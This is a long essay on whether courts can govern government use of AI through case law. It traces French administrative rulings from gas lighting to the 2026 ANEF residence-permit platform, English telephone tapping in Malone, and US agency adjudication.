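# Can courts govern government use of AI one case at a time?

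## How judges make law for the state, and what AI the state uses

Administrative law governs whom public authorities may tax, license, detain or pay benefits to, and how they must go about it. Legislatures write part of this law. Judges have made much of the rest one case at a time, as people took officials to court and later judges followed earlier rulings. Public authorities now leave parts of their decisions to software, from programs that calculate benefit payments to facial recognition cameras that look for wanted people in a crowd, and people who object to the software challenge it in the same courts.

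Those courts practise judicial review: they examine whether an authority acted lawfully, not whether it acted wisely. In 2023 UFC-Que Choisir, a French consumer association, asked the health ministry to stop doctors from setting up in areas that already had more doctors than average. The ministry did not answer, and the association sued in the Conseil d'État, the highest of France's administrative courts, which hear disputes between people and the state. The association lost on 1 October 2025. The Conseil d'État explained in its report on the year that granting the request would have meant changing health policy, which a judge may not do in the government's place.

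### From one dispute to a general rule

A widow named Trompier-Gravier held a permit to run a newspaper kiosk in wartime France. The prefect, the state's local representative, withdrew it, accusing her of trying to extort money from her manager. In 1944 the Conseil d'État annulled the withdrawal, regardless of whether the accusation was true. According to the textbook *Droit administratif français* (2013), the judges held that such a serious sanction was unlawful unless she had first had the chance to answer the accusations.

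That reasoning is not specific to kiosks, so other people whom the state punished could rely on it. From 1945 the Conseil d'État called such rules general principles of law. Stirn (2018) explained in *Les principes généraux du droit dans la jurisprudence du Conseil d'État*, when he headed the court's litigation section, that these principles outrank every administrative act. A minister therefore cannot set them aside by decree. They can even limit a statute's effect. In 1950 the court had to apply a law that barred "any administrative or judicial appeal" against a certain measure, and it ruled that the legislature could not have meant to exclude review for legality.

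Written law followed slowly. A 2000 act contained part of the right to answer, and a code on relations between the public and the administration, in force since January 2016, also included the judges' own rules, according to AP-HP's *Code des relations entre le public et l'administration* (2015), a summary from the Paris public hospital group. By 2016, courts had been applying the widow's rule for some seventy years.

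Administrative judges largely created French administrative law because the drafters of Napoleon's codes had left it out, as Bell and Lichère (2022) point out in *Introduction*. This is surprising because the French revolutionaries distrusted judges. A law of August 1790 barred the ordinary courts from laying down general rules and from interfering with the administration, and officials at first judged complaints against themselves. The Conseil d'État, which dates from 1799, began as an adviser and gained the lasting power to decide cases in its own name only in 1872, according to the textbook chapter *Le droit administratif* (2013). Writers who give administrative law a founding date choose the Blanco ruling of 1873, according to teaching material from the Université de Bordeaux. In that case, the court that settles conflicts of jurisdiction held that the Civil Code's rules for private people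 could not govern the state's liability for harm that its services cause.

The English constitutional lawyer A. V. Dicey concluded that French administrative law had developed from decided cases, much as English law had. The two systems differ in how a ruling becomes a precedent, an earlier decision that later courts follow. English judges argue at length from past cases, and lower courts must follow higher ones. For a long time, French administrative judgments were terse and cited no precedents. Bell and Lichère (2022), in *Institutional and Legal Context of Administrative Law*, describe the signals that lawyers use instead: how senior the bench was, and whether the Conseil d'État published the decision in its official reports. In 1982 the Conseil d'État allowed a new kind of challenge to a public contract but left the ruling out of those reports, and it lost influence.

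In Britain, the case that did most to organise the law on judicial review was one the claimants lost. In December 1983 the government barred staff at GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, from belonging to national trade unions, without consulting them. The unions sued, and in 1984 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled against them because the government had produced evidence that national security ruled out consultation. But the judges also held that courts may review powers ministers hold from the Crown, as well as those given by Parliament. One of them, Lord Diplock, wrote that the law had developed "upon a case to case basis", grouped the grounds for striking down a decision under three headings, and added that proportionality might one day join them. Proportionality is now on the checklist for civil servants in the Government Legal Department's *The Judge Over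 Your Shoulder* (2022).

### What judges check

A ground of review is a legal fault that allows a court to strike down a decision. English and French lawyers use different names for these grounds, but the grounds largely overlap.

A court can strike down a government rule because the authority that made it lacked the power to do so. Mann Singh, a Sikh, refused on grounds of religious freedom to pose bareheaded for his French driving licence photo. The Conseil d'État ruled for him in 2005, but because the minister had put the bare-head rule in a circular and had no authority to make rules that way (Bell and Lichère 2022, *Maintaining Legality*). Such a ruling leaves the minister free to try again with a proper legal basis. The same applies when a court strikes down a surveillance system because no law authorises it.

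The kiosk case was decided on fair procedure. The duty to give reasons is closely related. In 2009 the Conseil d'État quashed the certificate that admitted viewers over sixteen to Lars von Trier's film *Antichrist*, because the minister had called the film too violent without explaining how that justified the age limit. The requirement of rationality is easier for the authority to meet. Lord Diplock said a decision fails it only if it is "so outrageous in its defiance of logic" or of accepted morals that no sensible person could have reached it.

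The principle of equality forbids an authority to treat people differently without a good reason, though Stirn notes that the French principle has loosened enough to let a town music school charge richer families more. Under the Equality Act 2010, British public bodies must also consider the equality implications of their decisions. A police force that had never checked whether its software makes more mistakes with one group than with another would be open to challenge under this duty. Under the principle of proportionality, courts ask whether a measure burdens people more than its aim requires. Claimants have the least success when they allege abuse of power, meaning that an authority acted from a hidden improper motive. According to Bell and Lichère, claimants made this allegation before the Conseil d'État in about two hundred cases between 2017 and 2020 and did not prove it in any of them.

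The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The Administrative Court Judicial Review Guide 2025* (2025) describes the stages of a judicial review claim in England and Wales. The claimant first writes to the authority, then files the claim, and the authority responds. A judge then decides whether the case deserves a full hearing. If the claimant wins at that hearing, the court may quash the decision, order the authority to act or not to act, or declare what the law is. A claimant who cannot wait may ask for interim relief, a provisional order such as a suspension.

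### Agencies that make policy by deciding cases

American lawyers also use "adjudication" for a federal agency's decision in an individual case. The agency may announce new policy in its order, which courts can then review. In the leading example, directors of the Federal Water Service Corporation bought preferred stock in their own company and tried to convert it into common stock as part of a reorganisation. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, had no general rule against this but refused to approve it. The Supreme Court threw out the commission's order in 1943, then upheld a reworked version in 1947, in a ruling known as Chenery II (Ballotpedia's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* gives the sequence).

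Agencies have had wide freedom to make policy by deciding individual cases since *Chenery II*, according to Deacon (2024) in *Chenery II Revisited*, which also records increasingly fervent calls to end that freedom. The CGO's *Why the Court Should Reexamine Administrative Law's Chenery II Doctrine* says the change would most affect the National Labor Relations Board, the Federal Trade Commission and the Drug Enforcement Administration. Most other agencies had already moved to rulemaking, in which an agency issues general rules under powers that the legislature gave it. Phillips (2021), in *A Change of Policy*, describes this shift as decades long. Garvey (2017), in *A Brief Overview of Rulemaking and Judicial Review*, reports that the vast majority of American agency rules are made informally, usually by publishing a proposal, taking public comments and then settling the text. The teaching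 text on Open Casebook explains that courts mostly let an agency choose its method, and that a rule settles a question for everyone at once, while a case order can deal with something that nobody foresaw.

A statutory code differs from both because the legislature writes it, enacting general rules in advance as the European Union did with its AI Act. In practice, codes and case law borrow from each other. The kiosk rule moved from a judgment into a code, while a French rule on procedural mistakes began in a statute and was taken over by the courts. In 2011, Parliament provided that a flaw in a preliminary procedure makes a decision unlawful only if it could have influenced the outcome or if it deprived someone of a safeguard. The Conseil d'État widened this into a general principle that same year, and in 2018 Parliament repealed the article and left the matter to the judges.

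### The software in dispute

An automated decision is an official decision made entirely or mostly by software. This software varies widely, and so does what a judge can find out about it.

Some systems only do arithmetic. Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, runs on software that calculates each month's payment by formula from the earnings employers report. A clerk with the regulations and a calculator could check any result. When a result is wrong, the fault is in the formula, the code or the data.

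France's family-benefits agency, the CNAF, uses software to give each household a risk score, which estimates how likely its file is to contain an overpayment. Its inspectors look most closely at files with high scores. The software bases the score on traits associated with overpayments in past files. A household can therefore score high without having done anything wrong, because it resembles households that were overpaid.

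London's Metropolitan Police use live facial recognition, in which cameras film a street and software compares people's faces with a watchlist as they pass. The software turns each face into a set of numbers and measures how similar they are to the numbers for people on the list. It alerts an officer when the similarity exceeds a threshold that the police choose. A lower threshold helps the police find more of the people they are looking for, but also leads them to stop more people they have no reason to stop.

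Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, writes text in response to a written request. Officials use it to draft documents and sometimes to screen cases. In 2025 a team in the Trump administration gave ChatGPT descriptions of humanities grants and asked whether each related to diversity, equity and inclusion, and the government cancelled grants on a large scale. A chatbot can answer the same question differently on another day, and its explanation may not match the computation that produced the answer.

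Much of the software that has reached the courts is far simpler than ChatGPT. The Australian government, for instance, used an averaging formula to calculate unlawful welfare debts. Rulings about such systems still matter for newer AI because judges test the decision, whatever program produced it. A benefits office that accuses a claimant of fraud must have the legal power to act and must hear her side, whether a formula or a neural network picked her out. Other checks are harder to apply to newer systems. An expert can rerun a formula by hand if a judge doubts it, but there is much less to examine behind a chatbot's yes or no. An authority that can offer only the chatbot's answer may be unable to give adequate reasons for its decision.

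### Four measures

Rulings from different countries and decades can be compared by how long they took, whom they reached, whether their rules spread, and whether the authority obeyed.

Measuring how long it takes to correct a system through the courts requires five dates: when the authority began using the system, when the people affected, a journalist or an association found out about it, when someone filed a claim, when the court ruled, and when the practice changed. The authority is responsible for any years that pass before people find out, and a court can hardly shorten them, since nobody sues over a score they have never heard of. English rules make this worse, because a claimant must normally file within three months of the grounds for the claim arising. The court is responsible for the time between claim and ruling. Claims in France's administrative tribunals rose from 240,000 in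 2022 to more than 334,000 in 2025, and urgent applications from 47,000 to 73,000. The Conseil d'État's outgoing vice-president, Didier-Roland Tabuteau, expects AI to add to the load, with longer claims that cite invented precedents. Urgent procedures can still be fast. In April 2020, in the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, the Conseil d'État blocked a mayor's order that people wear masks in public.

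How many people a ruling affects depends on what the claimant challenged. The kiosk ruling gave one woman her permit back. In 2011 staff at a college in Lyon challenged the decree that had merged it with another college from January 2010, and won because the authorities had mishandled the required consultations. Annulling the decree affected everyone at the merged college. Because two years of teaching and administration rested on the merger, the judges postponed the annulment to 30 June 2012 so that the ministry could redo the procedure. A claimant in Britain may also challenge a policy or official guidance without waiting for an official to apply it to anyone, and a challenge to the rules behind a piece of software can affect everyone whose case the software processes.

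A rule spreads when later courts apply it to other facts. The Lyon case's test for procedural mistakes spread quickly, and within four months the Conseil d'État was using it in a tax dispute. The rule in the unpublished contract ruling of 1982 did not spread.

Compliance is the hardest to establish, because an authority can lose in court and carry on under a new legal basis, or stall. In April 1953 Rosan Girard, the communist mayor of a commune in Guadeloupe, declared the result of a local election after counting three of the four ballot boxes, because the police had seized the fourth. The prefect declared the election non-existent and held a new one in July, which the mayor's opponents won. The Conseil d'État ruled in 1957 that the prefect had no authority to decide the matter himself. By then Girard's opponents had held the majority for four years, and the government kept looking for ways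 around the judgment. Girard and his party eventually returned to power by winning an election.

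## How the Conseil d'État dealt with electricity, motor cars, explosives and computers

In the 1890s French gas companies kept bringing the Conseil d'État the same dispute. A town had given a company the exclusive right to light its streets and houses, and now wanted to let in electricity, which many of the contracts did not mention. Saint-Étienne had allowed the Edison company to run wires through its streets in return for a fee on every lamp. In *Compagnie du gaz de Saint-Etienne* (26 December 1891), the court held that the town had broken its obligations to the gas company, and it ordered an expert valuation of the loss.

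Over the next few years the court widened the monopoly. Towns had to pay for permitting overhead wires as well as buried cables, and even for asking the prefect to allow cables on roads outside their control. In 1898 the Saint-Étienne company won more than 600,000 francs. Large towns with gas contracts could not put in electric lamps, though villages that had never had gas could. *Les grands arrêts de la jurisprudence administrative* (Long, Weil and colleagues, 2007), the standard casebook, calls these rulings an obstacle to progress and notes that by about 1900 the judges were looking for a way to soften them.

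### A contract that did not mention electricity

In 1874, the town of Deville-lès-Rouen, in Normandy, gave its gas company the exclusive right to light the town, and in 1887 it extended the contract. From 1893 the two sides negotiated over electric light without reaching an agreement. In January 1897 the town signed with Lemoine, who was later replaced by an electricity company. The gas company claimed compensation, lost before the local administrative court, and appealed to the Conseil d'État in February 1898.

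In *Compagnie nouvelle du gaz de Deville-lès-Rouen* (10 January 1902) the court treated the contracts of 1874 and 1887 differently, although neither mentioned electricity. In 1874 the omission was easy to explain, and the court read it in the gas company's favour. By 1887 electric lamps were working in neighbouring places, so both parties were at fault for not settling the question. The court therefore had to work out what they had jointly intended.

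The judges found that the parties had intended the gas company to have the right to light the town by any means, and the town to be entitled to electric light. The town therefore had to offer the work to the gas company on the terms that the rival had accepted, and could hire the rival only if the gas company refused. It is hard to believe that anyone in Deville had this in mind in 1887. Long and colleagues describe the result as a solution in equity, which the judge could impose because the parties had been careless.

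The court also set the procedure for notifying the gas company. Deville argued that four years of talks amounted to a formal offer, but the judges disagreed. They gave the town one month to send the company a proper notice and the company another month to answer, and they postponed the question of damages until that was done. Lawyers could have foreseen this, because when the court ruled against another town, Maromme, in 1900, it mentioned that the town had never asked its gas company to supply electric light on the rival's terms.

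The rule covered contracts that did not deal with new kinds of lighting. When a contract had a clause on the subject, the judges applied the clause. In *Compagnie continentale du gaz c. Ville d'Argenton* (3 May 1912), they found that the clause did not oblige the gas company to match a competitor's offer, so the town owed the company damages for letting an electrician install lighting.

The idea behind the Deville ruling, that a company running a public service must keep it up to date, extended well beyond lighting. According to Long and colleagues, it led in 1910 to a ruling about trams, in which the court expressly recognised that a public authority may change a contract on its own initiative when the service needs it. French lawyers call the principle adaptability, or mutability, and the Université de Bordeaux still lists the Deville judgment first among its teaching documents on the subject.

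### The depot at Saint-Denis and the policeman's gun

The gas company and the town had a contract, but people who lived near the Fort de la Double-Couronne at Saint-Denis, outside Paris, had none with the army. From 1915 the army stored large quantities of grenades there and handled them constantly to supply the front. On 4 March 1916 the fort blew up. *Powder Factory Blown Up* (1916), an early press cable in New Zealand's Taranaki Daily News, reported dozens of deaths and a huge crater. A local industrialist asked the war minister to pay for his losses, and the minister refused.

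Under the separate liability rules that followed the Blanco ruling, a victim normally had to show that a public service was at fault. The textbook chapter *Section III* (2020) describes fault as still the principle, with liability without fault less and less exceptional. The industrialist could probably have won by proving fault, because Corneille, the member of the court whose job was to recommend a solution, had found faults in how the army ran the depot and proposed holding the state liable for them.

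In *Regnault-Desroziers* (28 March 1919), the judges instead held that storing and moving grenades so close to a large settlement, with makeshift organisation, created risks beyond those that neighbours normally have to tolerate. If an accident happened outside any act of war, the state had to pay whether or not anyone was at fault. The court sent the industrialist back to the minister to have the sum calculated.

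Maurice Hauriou, the leading commentator on administrative law of his day, attacked the reasoning in a note that now appears as *Conditions et limites de la responsabilité pour risque* (2014). He agreed that the victims should be compensated, but he worried about future explosions, when a criminal might have set off the depot and the army had done nothing wrong. He argued that liability without fault is really insurance, which a person owes only if he has agreed to provide it or a statute requires him to. He pointed to the 1898 law on accidents at work, which, after twenty years of rulings, courts were applying to a factory worker hit by a bomb from an aeroplane.

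His other objection was that a judge who announces a principle cannot control the total cost. Parliament usually limits payments by a fixed scale when it sets up a compensation scheme, because it knows that it cannot cover unlimited losses. Hauriou thought that Parliament should have dealt with munitions explosions, and a law of 3 May 1921, two years after the ruling and five after the explosion, did provide compensation for damage caused by establishments working for national defence. Compensation laws of this kind have since become familiar in France. *Les Regimes Legislatifs De Responsabilite Administrative En France* (2015) cites army damage and asbestos as areas where Parliament stepped in to get victims paid faster, although they could have used the ordinary legal routes.

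Hauriou was right that the principle would spread. Thirty years later it reached police firearms, for which the court had been slow to hold the state liable at all. In 1905 the court ruled on the claim of Tomaso Grecco, who said he had been wounded inside his house when a gendarme fired at a furious bull that had escaped in a Tunisian village. Académie de Versailles' *Grands arrêts* (2017), a set of teaching notes, explains that the judges accepted for the first time that the state could be liable for police operations, but rejected Grecco's claim for lack of proof. From then on, victims of police operations had to show a serious fault, which was much harder to prove than an ordinary mistake.

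A policeman in Paris fired at a car reported to be carrying suspects and killed a passer-by named Lecomte. His family sued. In *Lecomte* (24 June 1949), the Conseil d'État kept serious fault as the general requirement for liability but made an exception for "weapons or devices" that carry exceptional risks for people and property. If the harm they cause goes beyond what individuals must normally bear in return for having a police force, the state must pay even if the police were not at fault. Lecomte had not been careless, so his family won.

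Two years later, in *Consorts Baud* (11 May 1951), the Conseil d'État limited the exception. The Baud family had sued over harm caused in October 1945 by a police operation to find members of a criminal gang in Lyon. The Conseil d'État ruled that pursuing known offenders is a matter of criminal justice and that claims about it belong in the ordinary courts. The Bauds had to start again there, although a bystander can hardly tell whether the operation that hurt him counts as criminal justice.

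Courts still apply the Lecomte rule to each new weapon. During the yellow vest protests in Paris in January 2019, a man taking photographs was injured in the abdomen and blamed a police tear-gas grenade. He asked for 7,000 euros. On 31 May 2024 the Conseil d'État agreed with the lower court that this type of grenade is not exceptionally dangerous, even when police fire it from a launcher (no. 468316). He therefore had to prove serious fault, and could not. The ruling on this one type of grenade came five years and four months after the injury.

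### The driving certificate

In December 1913 the Paris prefect of police withdrew Louis Labonne's certificate to drive a motor car. Labonne challenged the decree of 10 March 1899 that had created the certificate, arguing that the president of the Republic had no power to issue it.

Labonne had good grounds to challenge the decree that required drivers to hold a certificate. Statutes from 1789–90 and 1884 put departments and towns in charge of road safety, and the textbook *L'essentiel du droit administratif général* confirms that no law authorized the president to issue the decree. If Labonne had won, every driving certificate in the country would have lost its legal basis. In *Labonne* (8 August 1919), the Conseil d'État held that the head of state may use his own powers, without permission from the legislature, to make safety rules that need to apply throughout the country. Towns and departments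 could still add stricter rules where local conditions called for them. Because cars were dangerous, the president could require a certificate, and the power to grant it included the power to withdraw it for serious breaches.

The judges decided who could write traffic rules rather than writing them themselves, and the government used the power almost at once. The Automobile Club's *1921, aux sources de la République routière* recounts that officials had prepared a law for 1914 to merge four sets of rules, for animal-drawn vehicles, road locomotives, bicycles and cars. The war delayed it, and the government issued the highway code by decree in 1921. With this power, a government can change a speed limit without waiting for a lawsuit or a vote.

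A power without a statute is dangerous because it has no obvious limit, although the Mann Singh ruling confirmed that ministers do not share this power. The question of how far officials may go with a new machine before Parliament has legislated arose again when the city of Nice connected software to its street cameras.

### Where Parliament took over

Road accidents raised a problem that the judges had partly created. In the Blanco case, which began when a wagon from a state tobacco factory ran over a girl, they ruled that claims against public services belonged in the administrative courts. By the middle of the twentieth century, this meant that someone hit by a government van sued in a different set of courts from someone hit by a grocer's van.

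Parliament ended the division with the law of 31 December 1957. Its first article gives the ordinary courts sole authority over any claim for damage "of any kind caused by any vehicle whatever". The public body is liable in place of the employee who was driving, according to a minister's written answer published by the Assemblée nationale. A case like Blanco's would now go to the ordinary courts, which her father was told in 1873 he could not use. Judges could not easily have made this change, because the obstacle was the division of work between the courts, and the Conseil d'État could not hand its cases to another court system on grounds of convenience.

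Although the rule was short, judges had to work out how to apply it. The Conseil d'État was still quoting it in a ruling of 17 November 1978 (no. 05029) about a lorry's collision with a parked roadworks vehicle.

Parliament acted much earlier on computers. In 1974 the French press reported on SAFARI, a project to link the state's files on individuals through a single identification number. The resulting protest led to the law of 6 January 1978 on data processing, files and liberties. The law created the CNIL, the French data protection regulator. It also barred officials from basing any administrative decision that involved judging a person's behaviour solely on automated processing that described the person's profile or personality. People gained the right to learn and challenge the reasoning behind automated processing when its results were used against them.

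No one had been physically injured, and linked files can harm people without their knowing it, so waiting for someone to sue would have been a poor way to find the problem. The 1978 law gave a permanent body the job of looking for it, and set the rule before most offices had the means to break it. The rule's weak point is the word "solely". An official who reads a computer's assessment and signs underneath it has arguably made the decision himself, and courts have to decide when that signature is a formality.

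### Why the four rulings lasted

| Ruling | Starting point | Years to the ruling | From claim to ruling | Who wrote the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deville-lès-Rouen, 1902 | Electric light in neighbouring places by 1887 | 15 | 3 years 10 months | The court |
| Regnault-Desroziers, 1919 | Grenades in the fort from 1915 | 4 | 2 years 4 months | The court; Parliament added a scheme in 1921 |
| Labonne, 1919 | Decree on motor cars, 1899 | 20 | 5 years 7 months | The head of state, with the court's approval |
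| Lecomte, 1949 | Police gunfire before the court in 1905 | 44 | 2 years 6 months | The court |

Guns, cars and electric lamps are all older than the dates in the table, so the true intervals are longer. Most of the delay came before anyone sued. Even Labonne's case, which was pending throughout a world war, spent less than six years in court.

Such delays did little damage to the rules because the technology hardly changed in the meantime. An electric lamp did the same job in 1902 as in 1887, and towns still had their gas contracts. The court even had time to correct a bad start. It had favoured the gas companies from 1891, but it saw towns struggling to get round its rulings and changed course eleven years later, while the problem remained. Towns that had paid damages in between bore the cost of the earlier approach.

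It also helped that claimants could tell what had harmed them and who was responsible. The gas company could see the wires, and the people of Saint-Denis knew which fort had exploded. The Lecomte family sued the wrong public body, but they knew who had fired. A household given a high risk score by the French family-benefits agency has no such visible evidence, and may think an inspector's visit is just bad luck.

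The judges also described risks and duties rather than machines, so "weapons or devices" could include a grenade launcher that nobody had in mind in 1949. Labonne, by contrast, lasted because it contained almost nothing about cars that could go out of date. In the Conseil d'État's 2017 volume on the First World War, Bernard Stirn places Labonne at the end of a founding period that began with Blanco, when the court laid the basis of French public law. He writes that the war hardly interrupted this work, and that nine in ten of the rulings published in those years had nothing to do with the war.

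These four examples also make the method look better than a full sample would, because casebooks print the rulings that lasted and present the Saint-Étienne line of 1891 as the mistake that Deville corrected. A fairer test is whether the old principles are still useful for dealing with a system that the judges of 1902 could not have imagined.

### A website for residence permits

Foreigners in France apply for and renew residence permits through an online platform called ANEF. Ten organisations that help migrants and homeless people, including Cimade and Secours Catholique, asked the Conseil d'État to order the state to repair it. The court largely agreed on 5 May 2026, applying principles it had developed for gas, trams and railways.

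French law attaches three such principles to any public service: equality, continuity and adaptability. Equality is already familiar as a ground of review. Continuity means that the service must not stop. The court relied heavily on this principle during the First World War, when the enemy held the coalfields and coal prices rose far beyond what gas contracts had assumed. Jean Barthélemy, writing in the same volume as Stirn, explains that the court ordered compensation for the gas suppliers so that lighting would continue. Adaptability is the duty that grew out of the Deville ruling.

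Users can enforce these principles themselves, a right that also grew out of a change of technology. When the Bordeaux tram company switched from horses to electricity, it stopped serving the Tivoli district. Residents formed an association, backed by the law professor Léon Duguit, and challenged the prefect for refusing to make the company restore the service. According to the Académie de Versailles, the court accepted in 1906 that such an association could sue. It then rejected the claim, because the prefect said that the line was not part of the company's contract and no competent court had yet ruled otherwise. The organisations in the ANEF case relied on the same kind of standing.

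*Public services* (2026), the Conseil d'État's press release on the decision, describes how the court applied all this to a website. The manager of a service must correct malfunctions that unduly restrict access or stop people from using their legal rights. If the online route is compulsory, people must be able to complete it, and for residence permits the state must also offer help and another way to apply. The judges acknowledged that the interior ministry had set up a contact centre, support points and a fallback procedure, but still found that faults in the platform seriously affected applicants' rights.

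The platform's most damaging fault was that it often failed to issue or renew certificates in time. Someone who applies in time to renew a permit should receive a certificate that extends their rights while the office processes the file. People left without one lost the right to remain, at least on paper. Although the ministry had recently announced more staff and automatic twelve-month renewals, the court gave the state six months to ensure that everyone entitled to a certificate gets one. It also ordered changes to the rules behind the certificate, because some benefit and housing bodies were refusing to accept it.

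Another order concerned the design of the software. For technical reasons, ANEF did not let a person apply for a permit on a second ground, such as family ties, while an application on another ground was pending. No law forbade such applications, and people applying outside the platform could make them. The programmers had in effect added a condition to French immigration law. This could harm applicants, since a refusal may bring an order to leave the country before officials have looked at the other ground. The court required the state to change the platform within six months, and to let users correct errors and add documents.

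Most of the conditions that helped the older rulings were present. The people harmed could see the harm, the state was the obvious defendant, and organisations that saw many applicants could show that the problem was widespread. The judges also did not need to understand how the platform worked. They compared what it let people do with what the law let them do, and ordered the state to correct the difference. That approach would help much less against software that gives every applicant an answer without showing the reason.

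Compliance is also harder to check than it was in 1902, when the only question was whether Deville had sent its gas company a notice within the month. The ministry's six-month deadline passed in early November 2026, and the organisations will have to judge from the applicants who come to them whether certificates now arrive on time.

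## Telephone tapping in England and gas prices in the United States

The French judges who dealt with electric light and exploding grenades could start from a contract, the duties of a public service, or the state's liability for harm. In 1979 an English judge had to decide whether the police could lawfully listen to a man's telephone calls, and he could find no English rule against it. The American officials who set the price of natural gas had a legal standard and the power to apply it, but they were applying it to thousands of companies one at a time.

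### A telephone call in a policeman's notebook

In March 1977 the police charged James Malone, an antique dealer from Dorking in Surrey, with handling stolen goods. At his trial the next year it emerged that the investigating officer's notebook contained details of one of Malone's telephone conversations. The prosecution admitted that the Home Secretary, the minister in charge of policing, had signed a warrant to intercept it. Two juries failed to agree on the main charges, and in 1979 the prosecution gave up.

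Malone would probably never have known about the tapping without the notebook. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Malone v. the United Kingdom* (1984), the authorities did not tell people whose calls they had tapped, even after an investigation ended, and their policy was to keep the results out of court. The Post Office, which ran the telephones, made the recordings, and a special unit of the Metropolitan Police wrote down the useful parts. In the 1970s the Home Secretary generally approved a little over 400 telephone warrants a year in England and Wales.

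No statute had created the power to tap telephones. Officials had arrived at it by analogy, much as a court might have. Ministers had ordered the opening of letters since early times, and Post Office statutes from 1710 onwards acknowledged the practice without stating where the power came from. In 1880 a court held that a telephone conversation counted as a telegraphic communication. Until 1937 the police arranged taps directly with the head of the Post Office, which believed that anyone who ran a telephone system was free to listen in. The Home Secretary then decided that the old power over letters was wide enough to cover telephones, and that the Post Office should tap a line only on his warrant. In 1957 an official committee under Lord Birkett agreed that it was hard to see why the power should stop at letters and telegrams.

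Despite the analogy, opening letters and tapping telephones differ in law. Someone who opens another person's letter without authority interferes with that person's property, so the victim can sue, but recording a call from a wire inside a telephone exchange touches nothing that belongs to the caller.

### Why Malone lost in London

Malone sued the Metropolitan Police Commissioner in October 1978, seeking a declaration that tapping his line without his consent was unlawful, even with a warrant. Sir Robert Megarry, the senior judge of the Chancery Division, heard eight days of argument in January 1979 (ICLR, *Malone v. Metropolitan Police Commissioner*, 1979) and gave judgment on 28 February.

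He went through the rules that might have helped Malone. Apart from copyright, nobody owns the words that travel along a telephone line, so Malone had no property claim. The Post Office made its recordings on its own premises, so there was no trespass. It owed its subscribers no duty to keep their conversations confidential. English law had no general right to privacy, and no narrower right to hold a telephone conversation undisturbed at home. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and correspondence, but at that time the Convention bound Britain only as a treaty, and people could not enforce it in English courts.

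Malone also argued that no law had given the authorities the power to tap telephones, the kind of argument that had won Mann Singh his case about the driving licence photo. Megarry replied that they did not need such a law. If tapping broke no rule, the police could do it "simply because there is nothing to make it unlawful". On this view the state has the same freedom as a private person, and the police may use any new technology until somebody forbids it.

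The case summary *Malone v Commissioner of the Police for the Metropolis (No 2)* quotes Megarry as untroubled by the lack of English precedent, since "there has to be a first time for everything". He held back because of the type of rule the subject needed. The year before, in the Klass case, the Strasbourg court that enforces the Convention had accepted West Germany's system of secret surveillance because of the safeguards around it. Megarry compared the two countries and found none of those safeguards in English law. He wrote that nobody could feel any pride in English law on this subject.

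Megarry thought that English judges might just be able to ban tapping through the common law, the body of rules that judges make. But a total ban would have been wrong, because the police sometimes have good reason to listen. Rules were needed on which crimes justified a tap, who approved it, how long it lasted and who checked. That would mean creating new offices with defined duties, which a judge cannot do when deciding a dispute between an antique dealer and a police commissioner. Megarry said that telephone tapping "cries out for legislation", restricted his ruling to taps by the Post Office under warrant for police work on crime, and dismissed the claim. Malone had to pay £9,011 towards the Commissioner's costs, on top of £5,443.20 to his own lawyers.

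Megarry arguably gave up too early. He could have declared tapping unlawful and left the government to ask Parliament for the power, which would have produced a statute quickly. The police would have lost their taps in the meantime, including those on dangerous criminals, and Megarry plainly thought that telephone users and police both deserved better than an all-or-nothing answer. But by leaving tapping lawful, he removed any pressure on the government to act.

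According to Hansard (1979), the official record of debates, Home Secretary Merlyn Rees told Parliament eight days after the judgment that tapping under warrant was not illegal and that only the Strasbourg institutions could decide whether it met the Convention. In April 1980 his successor announced that there would be no legislation. He said a statute would let the courts inquire into interception, which would limit its usefulness to investigators.

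Instead the government asked a judge, Lord Diplock, to monitor the warrants. He examined a random selection and reported in 1981 that he was satisfied with them. That year a Royal Commission recommended regulating police surveillance by statute, although it had found no evidence of abuse. The government did not adopt the proposal, and it defeated attempts in Parliament to add the warrant procedure to a telecommunications bill.

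### The test that Malone won on in Strasbourg

Malone applied to Strasbourg in July 1979. The European Court of Human Rights ruled on 2 August 1984, five years later.

Article 8 lets a public authority interfere with private life only if the interference is "in accordance with the law" and necessary in a democratic society for a purpose on a fixed list, such as preventing crime. The British government thought that Megarry's judgment settled the first condition. The Strasbourg judges accepted that the tap was lawful in England but found that it did not meet that condition.

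They read the phrase as a test of the law's quality. An interference must have a basis in domestic law, written or unwritten. The public must be able to find out what that law is, and it must be precise enough for people to foresee, as far as is reasonable, when the authorities may use their powers. The government objected that foresight makes no sense for secret surveillance, because a suspect who could predict a tap would stay off the telephone. The court agreed that a suspect need not be able to predict a particular tap, but held that the law must make clear to everyone in what circumstances and on what conditions the authorities may listen. If the law gives officials discretion, it must set the limits of that discretion.

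Britain had detailed procedures for tapping telephones. Each warrant named one telephone number, lasted at most two months at first, and was reviewed every month. The judges credited the procedures with keeping the number of warrants low. But nobody could say with reasonable certainty which parts were law and which ministers could change on their own. The government argued that a clause in the Post Office Act 1969 had turned the existing practice into law. Megarry had not read the clause that way. The European Commission of Human Rights, which considered the case first, pointed out that the authorities had since widened the definition of "serious crime" twice without going back to Parliament.

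The court took the same approach to "metering", in which the Post Office recorded the numbers a subscriber dialled and sometimes passed the list to the police. English law neither prohibited nor regulated this. The lack of law was why Malone had lost in London, and also why he won on metering in Strasbourg.

The government had refused to reveal whether it had tapped Malone on other occasions, and it denied ever metering his line. The judges did not need to find out, because as a suspected receiver of stolen goods he belonged to a group on whom the police might use these methods, and the existence of the system was enough of an interference for him to complain about it. This matters for any secret technology, since people can rarely prove that an authority has used it on them.

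Once the court had found the law too unclear, it did not consider whether the safeguards were strong enough. A government could therefore comply by writing its existing practice into a statute. In October 1984 the Home Secretary, Leon Brittan, began his account of the judgment to Parliament by noting that the court had acknowledged the detailed procedures (Hansard, *Telephone Tapping*, 1984).

The Interception of Communications Act followed in 1985. According to the legal author Hilaire Barnett, it made intentional interception a crime and allowed the Home Secretary to issue warrants on grounds of national security, serious crime or the country's economic well-being. The government's 1980 account of its practice had listed only the first two, so ministers had more published grounds for interception after their defeat than before it. Callers gained too, because the limits were now in a statute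 that ministers could not change by announcement.

The 1985 Act was not clear enough about communications that crossed the border. It allowed warrants for them with no restriction on whose messages officials could collect. In *Liberty and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights applied the Malone test to those warrants and found that they failed it too. By then, Parliament had replaced the Act.

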